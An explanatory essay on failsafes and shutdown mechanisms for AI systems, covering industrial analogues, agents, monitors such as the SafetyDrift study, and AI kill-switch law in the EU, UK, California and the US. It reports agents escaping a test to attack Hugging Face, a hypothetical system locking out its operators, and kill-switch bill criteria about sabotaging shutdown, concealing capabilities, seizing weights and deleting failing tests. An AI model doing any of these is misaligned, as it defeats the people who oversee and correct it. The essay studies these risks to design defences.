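# Safety protocols and failsafes for AI: what developers should build, and when a failsafe for a learning system is adequate

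## What a failsafe is, and what makes a learning system different

A failsafe is a measure that brings a system to a safe state when something has gone wrong, including when the ordinary safeguards have failed. Examples include the stop button beside an escalator and the valve that shuts a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. The US Congress required one such device, continuous brakes, on interstate trains as early as 1893, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. AI systems now write and run code, use accounts and operate machines, and US policymakers have proposed that they too should have an emergency stop. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe these proposals as requiring a way to interrupt an AI system quickly, or restrict what it is doing, during an incident. They compare this with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants,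 whose components engineers have had decades to work out.

### The four parts of a failsafe

Every failsafe has a trigger, which is the observation or threshold that sets it off. A decision rule determines what command, if any, to issue in response, and some component has to carry out that command. Every failsafe also has a safe state, a condition in which the system does no further harm.

All four are easy to identify in a process plant. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a typical arrangement that protects a tank from excess pressure. A transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to a logic solver, a controller reserved for safety functions. The logic solver compares the reading with a preset limit called "high high". (A lower limit, "high", only raises an alarm.) When the reading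 passes the upper limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which then closes the large shutdown valve in the pipe. The trigger is a pressure above the limit, the decision rule is a comparison of two numbers, the valves carry out the action, and the safe state is a tank with its flow shut off.

The command in this example is the loss of a signal, so that a power cut has the same effect as a command to close. Power holds the shutdown valve open against a spring, which closes the valve when the power goes. Similarly, a transmitter that detects a fault in itself can force its output to zero, or to a value outside the valid range, so that nobody mistakes it for a real measurement. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends the principle particularly for valves and other actuators, since these are often the least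 reliable part of a shutdown system. A brief loss of power will shut down a healthy plant, and Lundteigen treats these occasional needless stops as a drawback that operators accept when they put safety ahead of production.

The shutdown system is also separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure within its normal range, while the failsafe has its own sensor and logic solver, and usually its own valve. If one logic solver served every safety function, a single fault in it could disable process shutdown, emergency shutdown and fire detection together. *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, a binding rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires an emergency shutdown system to work independently of other systems and to enter or keep a safe condition if a fault disables it. Staff in the control centre must also be able to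 bring the facility to a safe condition by a route that bypasses all programmable equipment.

Decision rules can be more complex than a single comparison. In a Norwegian railway signalling system that Lundteigen describes, the signal turns green only if two controllers both call for it, and either one can cancel it. The train therefore waits whenever they disagree.

Some failsafes work only if a person who sees the danger decides to trigger them. Anyone who sees a rider in trouble on an escalator, for example, may press the stop button without permission or expertise. Perez recounts a case where this failed, at Davis station near Boston on February 27, 2026. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit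 employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

### The chance that it does not work

Engineers express such failures as a probability of failure on demand. A demand is an event that calls for the failsafe, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the failsafe does not work at that moment:

probability of failure on demand = P(no safe response, given a demand)

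For a well-designed system in which a human operator has to respond, HSE assumes a failure probability of 0.1, or one failure in ten demands. If such an alarm occurs once every two years, about one will go unanswered every twenty years. Automatic systems can be much more reliable, and industrial standards sort them into numerical reliability levels. But the figure always refers to a stated function and a stated kind of demand, so it does not account for a hazard that nobody thought to include in the trigger.

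### Stopping, or carrying on with less

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Which state is safe depends on the system and what it is doing. In Lundteigen's examples, an oil facility shuts down, but some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could let it run out of control. A nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft in trouble flies on to the nearest suitable airport. Lundteigen adds that moving into a safe state can itself be dangerous, since an airbag that inflates without a crash may cause one. Where no single state is safe in every situation, designers choose the one that suits the most critical mode of operation.

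Engineers therefore distinguish fail-safe systems, which stop doing their job and settle into a defined condition, from fail-operational systems, which keep working, if only in a reduced mode. They do not use "fail-operational" consistently. Stolte and colleagues reserve it for systems that keep their full performance after a fault. They use "fail-degraded" for reduced operation, such as the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip slowly. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whose work they review, counts a minimal level of service as fail-operational. His wider sense fits AI services better, since a developer who does not want to switch a model off will usually offer a reduced service instead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something close to this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Perez, classifiers, which are programs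 that sort requests by content, diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Neither label applies to a whole machine in all circumstances. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system that has two motors. If one motor develops a fault and its protection puts it into a state where it exerts no force, that motor has failed safe. Whether the car is safe depends on the other motor. If that motor can supply all the force that steering requires, the driver loses nothing. If it is somewhat weaker, the car still steers but with less force in reserve. If it is too weak to steer safely, the car is in danger, even though the faulty motor did what its designers intended. The safe state that matters is therefore that of the whole car, plant or aircraft, and switching off a component is only a means of reaching it.

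### Failsafe and safety protocol

A safety protocol is a procedure fixed in advance that sets out who checks what and who does what when a check fails, including who may restart a plant after a shutdown valve has stopped it. For example, in US federal regulations, eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures* requires the owner of a site that handles dangerous chemicals to have written instructions that state when an emergency shutdown is required and make qualified operators responsible for it. The instructions must also cover the startup that follows an emergency shutdown, and the owner must certify every year that they are current.

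The failsafe is one part of such a protocol. A plant can have an excellent valve but no agreed rule on when to close it by hand, or extensive written procedures but a valve that sticks.

### What "learning" means

An ordinary controller follows rules that an engineer wrote down. The pressure limit for a tank, for example, is a number in a document that anyone with access can look up. In machine learning, computers instead learn patterns and form associations from data, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

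Training does this. A training program gives the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired one, and slightly adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, so that the next output will be closer. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Where no desired output exists, the program can use a reward instead, scoring what the model did and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a file of weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. Nobody wrote these numbers individually, and no line in the file corresponds to a rule such as "close the valve above this pressure". CSET contrasts this with control theory, whose methods let engineers validate an aircraft or a car as having an extremely low chance of failure, whereas modern machine learning came with no comparable guarantee.

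A learning system, then, is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, and may change again later. It helps to separate the ways in which it can change. Write *w* for the weights and *c* for the context, meaning everything the model receives as input at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the results of earlier actions. A language model turns these into probabilities for possible outputs,

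P(output | *w*, *c*),

and the software usually draws the output at random from them.

Developers commonly freeze a model before release, which means they hold the weights *w* fixed, so every user of that version has the same weights. The model's behaviour still varies, because a new context gives new probabilities, and even the same context can produce different outputs on different draws.

Retraining changes *w* and in effect produces a new version. Developers have practical reasons to do it. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at the manufacturer Bosch, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. Each new configuration calls for an update, but an update can make the model worse on configurations it had already learned, which is called forgetting. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining on it was often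 infeasible because the machines produce too much. Methods designed for continual learning did better than simpler kinds of updating and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives. For anyone responsible for a failsafe, forgetting matters more than this improvement, because a system that passed a test before an update may fail it afterward.

Much of the change in general-purpose AI comes after the first long round of training. The second International AI Safety Report, excerpted in *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements in capability increasingly come from "post-training" techniques, such as refining a model for specific tasks.

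The system can also adapt while *w* stays the same. Many AI products have a memory that stores notes from earlier sessions and puts them back into the context later. Suppose an AI system that maintains a company's servers records that a certain warning was harmless the last three times. Next month it reads that note and ignores the warning. A comparison of the weight files would show no difference, yet the system's behavior has changed in a situation where a failsafe might depend on that behavior.

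### Agents, and the program around the model

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as code, accounts or machines. According to Perez, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it can directly use file systems, browsers and outside services, so it carries out actions that a chatbot would only describe. Some agents propose each action for a person to approve, while others run continuously and people can only override them.

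An agent has at least two components. The model only produces output, and a separate program, often called a scaffold or harness, acts on it. Suppose an agent is asked to free up disk space. The model receives the task and a list of tools, and it produces a line of text that names the delete tool and a folder. At this point the disk is unchanged. The program reads the line, calls the operating system with whatever permissions the company has granted, deletes the folder and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task is done or something interrupts it.

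A failsafe can intervene between a model's output and the action that follows. The program can refuse a call, or an administrator can withdraw its permissions, without changing the model. Feldgoise and colleagues place possible interventions at several levels, from the chips and data centres that run an AI system to the software and network connections through which it acts. They point out that whoever controls a level may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. A job that an agent has started on another company's server may keep running after the model has stopped, so an idle model does not prove that the system is in a safe state.

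### Where learning disturbs the scheme

HSE's guidance, written with chemical plants in mind, already singled out learning systems, treating their use to control a process directly as novel and calling for an adequate assessment of the risks. Of the four parts of a failsafe, learning most directly complicates the trigger and the safe state. Someone has to specify in advance which observation means danger, and which condition counts as harmless for a system with many actions under way. The decision rule can remain a plain comparison, unless developers use a second learned model for it. The part that acts can also remain ordinary engineering, but only while the agent cannot reach it. A sufficiently capable agent can work against the mechanism meant to halt it, whereas a train, as Perez observes, resists a stop only through its momentum.

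## Why developers are expected to build the safeguards, and what the law requires

In older industries, the duty to fit a failsafe falls mostly on whoever runs the equipment. The brake law of 1893 applied to the railroads, and the US rule on emergency shutdown procedures applies to the owner of the chemical site. Manufacturers carry part of the duty too, and under the European Union's machinery rules, for example, they must normally fit an emergency stop before selling a machine. With AI, one company often fills both roles, because it trains a model, runs it on servers it owns or rents, and sells access over the internet.

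### The case for the builder

The moral argument is that a developer creates the risk and collects the revenue, so it should pay to contain that risk instead of leaving the cost to strangers. There is also a practical argument, based on what the developer knows and controls.

A developer has the training records, the failed tests and the logs of earlier versions, while a customer sees only the model's output. Nobody can tell what rules a model follows by reading its weights, so even the developer learns much of what it knows about the model by testing, but the developer can test versions that outsiders never see. The developer also decides which servers run the model. A customer can stop using the model and cancel any accounts it gave to an agent, but only the developer or the cloud company that hosts the model can stop it for everyone, and normally only the developer can replace it with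 an earlier version.

Some safeguards are also much easier to build in from the start than to add later. Giving each of an agent's tasks its own credentials, for example, lets an operator cancel one task and leave the rest running. If the tasks share credentials, the operator has to stop all of them, and separating them later means reworking every connection to an outside service. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

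Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, under a protocol fixed in advance, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. In the cases where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity, the part a builder can supply, for physical harms and for agents. The proportions are rough because language models did the coding, but they suggest that a duty to build safeguards matters most for systems that take actions.

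The argument from control is limited for developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy that the developer cannot stop. Their chance to limit the danger comes almost entirely before release.

### From Turing to the Seoul commitments

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, supposed that machines might come to think better than people do. He suggested that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but did not say who would do it. He thought the human species would feel humbled even if the machines were kept subservient.

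Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was less confident about the switch. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is over. He argued that whoever starts such a machine should be sure that the purpose built into it is the one they want. If Wiener is right, much of the responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, because the operator may never get a chance to correct a mistake.

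Sixteen AI companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, accepted a version of this responsibility when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below them. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

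In the same month, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. The one-third figure reflects a judgment that safety deserves effort comparable to capability, not a costing of particular safeguards. A company could meet the target and still have no tested way to shut down an agent, so the target works better as a statement of priorities than as a test of whether a developer has done its duty.

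### Objections to the builder's duty

Safeguards take time and money, and a company that delays a release to test its shutdown procedure can lose customers to one that does not. This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary promises, which come under the most pressure when a rival is about to release something better, but a much weaker objection to a rule that binds every competitor. Some of the companies seem to agree. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators embedded in the companies and coordinated checks on capability. His counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea the same day. Perez, who reports this, adds that such proposals deal with the pace of development and leave open how to stop a system already in operation.

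Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, argues that safeguards help developers compete rather than hold them back. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In his view, developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products sooner, enter higher-stakes markets and win customers from their rivals. This is plausible when a failure would hurt the customer, as it would if an agent mishandled a bank's payments, but less so when it would hurt other people. Beall gives no figures to support his claim.

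The same claim exposes another difficulty. If a failsafe leads companies into higher-stakes markets, it may license riskier deployment and use up the safety it provides. In the simplest case,

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of dangerous situations in a year, *p* is the probability of failure on demand and *L* is the average harm when the failsafe does not work. Suppose that an agent without a failsafe gets into two dangerous situations a year. Then *p* is 1 and the expected harm is 2*L*. The developer adds a failsafe that works nine times out of ten and, reassured, lets the agent take on ten times as much dangerous work. The expected harm is now 20 × 0.1 × *L*, which is again 2*L*. If the new work is also more critical, *L* rises and the public is worse off than before. And the developer may have overestimated how well the failsafe works. None of this is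 a reason to leave the failsafe out, because a company under competitive pressure may expand the agent's work anyway. But it does mean that permission for riskier uses should depend on measured reliability, and that the mere presence of an off switch should earn a developer very little.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They describe a rogue system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it, and they object that good science fiction "makes for bad policy". Their scenario is a fair warning against a switch that the system can access. Even a working off switch can cause harm if hospitals or power grids depend on the model, and its developer has to plan for that too.

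A developer can build its own failsafe but should not be the one to judge it, much as a manufacturer builds a pressure valve that someone else inspects. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has compared leaving AI regulation to the companies with letting a fox guard the henhouse. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves the problem, since the auditor wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). As one remedy, Newsom's advisers suggest that state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

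Others think that deployers and public institutions are better placed to prevent harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on model capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, roughly the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This supports their view, because Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion. Feldgoise and colleagues add that different incidents need different switches. A company can block a malicious customer by closing an account or filtering an internet address, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several organizations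 to act together.

These are good reasons not to rely on the developer alone, but the developer still has a part to play. A hospital can disconnect an agent from its records, but it cannot withdraw a defective model from every other hospital. Perez would impose a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone can do so, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure behind it. The developer would then have one duty among several, and stopping an agent would not depend on any one company's competence or goodwill.

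Finally, safety research can make models more capable, and so hasten the dangers it addresses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better, partly to communicate goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn language models into the useful assistants behind ChatGPT. The overlap between safety and capability research also makes safety budgets hard to audit. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety work. This is a reasonable objection to a spending target such as the one-third proposal, but a weak one to the safeguards most directly related to a failsafe, because being able to revoke an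 agent's credentials or restore last month's version does not make the model more capable.

### A thin body of law

If competition weakens voluntary promises, the natural remedy is law, but there is little of it so far. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez found that US state AI statutes require companies to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt a running system.

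### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) is the closest legal equivalent to a factory's red stop button. It requires the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design each high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 4(e), the overseers must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must then assign competent people to use them.

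This division answers the objection that deployers are better placed, since each party has the task it can perform. But the Act does not define the safe state, and Perez notes that it also does not specify who may stop the system, when, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Article 14 also does not cover every powerful model. It applies to high-risk systems, a category made up mainly of listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure, and safety components of regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But article 14 does not require them to build a stop button into the model itself.

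The original timetable applied the article to most listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duty until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Britain's refusal

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*. The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, or if developers elsewhere kept building such models, according to Slashdot's *UK Government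 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Reynolds argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it tried. Officials also fear that the country's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is instead pursuing an international agreement, which his office calls the Manchester Compact. Britain plans to seek the agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

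The reason the government gave in September is a stronger argument against a national off switch than against requiring developers to build safeguards. Britain cannot switch off a server in another country, but it could bar companies from selling a model that they have no tested way of stopping. The Labour MP Liam Byrne similarly argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether developers would accept those terms or leave the market depends on Britain's bargaining power, and the government evidently doubts that Britain has enough.

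### California, from veto to recommendations

California has more leverage, because several of the largest developers are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to build a shutdown capability. The bill applied chiefly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people ran from published weights.

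Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of context or risk, and he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The first objection is less persuasive against requiring an off switch than against most other rules, because a developer can hardly know in advance which uses of a general-purpose model will be dangerous, and the switch has to exist before the developer finds out.

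A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. A large developer must write a safety framework for its frontier models, publish it and comply with it, according to a summary by the California State Assembly. This makes the company's own promises legally binding, but the law doesn't require it to promise a shutdown capability. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. According to the California Legislature, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

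After a summer of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. He asked experts to consider a shutoff and independent audits but did not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He appointed four advisers, and the proposals before them included placing independent evaluators inside the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

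The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through deployment, and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. A demonstration is much better than a written promise because observers can see whether the shutdown fails. The advisers also want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

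In early December 2026 these remained recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognizes the risks of frontier models and agents but, as Perez notes, gives nobody the power to halt a deployment. Its section on frontier models disclaims any mandatory approval before release. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

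Under deadlines set on December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could include a tested means of shutdown. But the accord's commitments are voluntary, so companies still face competitive pressure to do less.

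### The AI Kill Switch Act

A binding federal duty exists only in proposed bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite a Senate bill and another House bill among recent kill-switch proposals. Congress had enacted no such law by October, according to Perez. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

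In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) addresses all three questions. It would apply to systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

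Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that begins with slowing a system or disabling one capability, and includes moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which partly addresses the concern that shutting a system down could itself cause harm.

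The government's power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident". Any of four events counts, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
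- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization.

Once the Secretary has consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that such an incident has occurred, the government may order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

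A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system after a shutdown, which is one of the gaps Perez found in existing instruments.

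The sponsors present the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the government's June order to Anthropic, but its definition of a covered incident does not clearly cover either case. The attack began in an internal test, and the bill exempts structured testing. A regulator could argue that the exemption no longer applied because OpenAI's agents had left the controlled environment before they did harm, but the company could argue that it still did. In Anthropic's case, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model had caused harm or pursued a goal of its own. The bill allows the government to order a stop only after an incident "has occurred".

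The definition is otherwise very broad. Read literally, it covers both a system trying to escape its developer's control and an agent that deletes a failing software test so that its work looks finished, since that agent has also pursued a goal its operator did not intend. Even for the deleted test, the company would have to report to the government within 15 days, and the Secretary could order a proportionate response.

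## Why failsafes are hard to specify for systems that learn

An engineer who writes a failsafe for one system has a narrower job than the drafters of the AI Kill Switch Act but faces many of the same problems. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its mailbox, accounting software and bank account to answer suppliers and pay their invoices. A first draft of the failsafe might block the action, withdraw the agent's permissions and call the finance manager if the agent tries to pay more than $10,000, pay anyone not on the approved supplier list, or send a file marked confidential outside the company. This draft has a trigger, a decision rule, a component that acts and a safe state, and a programmer could build it quickly.

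### Conditions that nobody listed

The draft does not cover an invoice the agent pays twice, an approved supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed, or an email in which the agent accepts a price rise. It also misses salary figures the agent types into a message instead of attaching as a file. The company can add a rule for each of these, but it will still have none for cases it did not foresee.

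Engineers who protect a tank cannot list every cause of failure either, but they mostly do not need to, because a blocked outlet, a failed pump and a runaway reaction all raise the pressure, which they can measure. No single measurement covers an office agent's mistakes in this way. The total that leaves the bank account in a day comes closest, and a cap on it would limit some unforeseen errors, but nothing similar exists for the content of emails.

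A list of rules can work well on the cases it was written for and badly on others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text patterns that screens an agent's proposed actions before they run. On two collections of examples that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules, the patterns missed about 6 percent of the actions they should have blocked. On a third collection, drawn from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases, they missed 46 of 87, or 53 percent. The miss rate rose because the kind of work had changed, even though nobody in the test was trying to evade the rules.

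### Errors that give no fault signal

A pressure transmitter can signal its own fault with a reading outside the valid range, but a language model has no invalid range and always produces some output. Suppose a supplier owes the company money and sends a credit note in a layout unlike anything in the agent's training data, and the agent mistakes it for an invoice. No component has broken, and the payment order has a plausible amount, an approved payee and the correct format, so the draft failsafe isn't triggered.

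Developers can treat it as a warning when a model assigns a low probability to its answer, or they can add a detector for unusual inputs. Both help, but a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and the detector is usually another learned component that developers have to tune on the unusual inputs they already have. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also point out in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a system that runs for long periods without a reset has more time to drift from its specification and to meet conditions it was not built for.

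### Harm in small steps

Suppose a supplier asks the office agent for a record of past payments. The agent opens the ledger, copies the relevant pages into a working file, and attaches the file to a reply. The file also contains other suppliers' bank details. Opening the ledger and replying to the supplier were each reasonable, but the combination causes harm, so a trigger that examines one action at a time may never fire.

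Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, call this pattern safety drift and tried to predict it. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks in four groups: communication, data handling, system administration and fixing code. After each step they placed the run on one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the most sensitive data the agent had opened, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. From 285 of the runs they estimated how often an agent moved from each level to each other level in one step. If **P** is the table of those probabilities, then

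P(violation within *h* steps, starting from level *i*) = the entry for *i* and "violated" in **P**ʰ,

where **P**ʰ is the table multiplied by itself *h* times. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code fixing, the chance stayed below 5 percent from any level.

Their monitor looks up this probability after each step and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. On the 72 remaining runs, it caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8 percent. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2 percent. When shown the last three steps, the model still caught only 57.9 percent, and its false-alarm rate rose.

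However, this comparison makes the monitor look better than it is. The labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent used, so a run could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts before sending the message. The judge may have been right to let some of those runs pass. The type of task also explains most of the result. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it started would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97 percent) and falsely flagged 20 of 171 harmless runs (12 percent). That is about as good as the monitor, though the rule lacks the monitor's step-by-step timing.

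The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against judging steps separately than for this monitor. For the office agent, it suggests keeping a running record of what the agent has read and treating any outgoing message differently once that record includes bank details.

### When stopping does harm

The draft failsafe ends by withdrawing the agent's permissions, which assumes that an agent unable to act is harmless. That is probably true when the agent has no task in progress, but suppose the trigger fires after it has sent 60 of 200 salary payments. The other 140 people go unpaid, and if the agent had not yet recorded the first 60 payments, whoever restarts the job may pay those people twice. The way to stop a single payment also depends on how far it has gone. Before the order leaves the company, the program can drop it. Once the bank has the order, someone must ask the bank to cancel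 it, and if only the agent's login was set up to do that, the failsafe has removed the access needed to cancel the payment.

Even the simplest failsafe carries some of this risk. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that when people rely on a system to prevent harm, they need spare capacity as well as a failsafe. In the office, that could be a clerk who knows how to run the payroll by hand.

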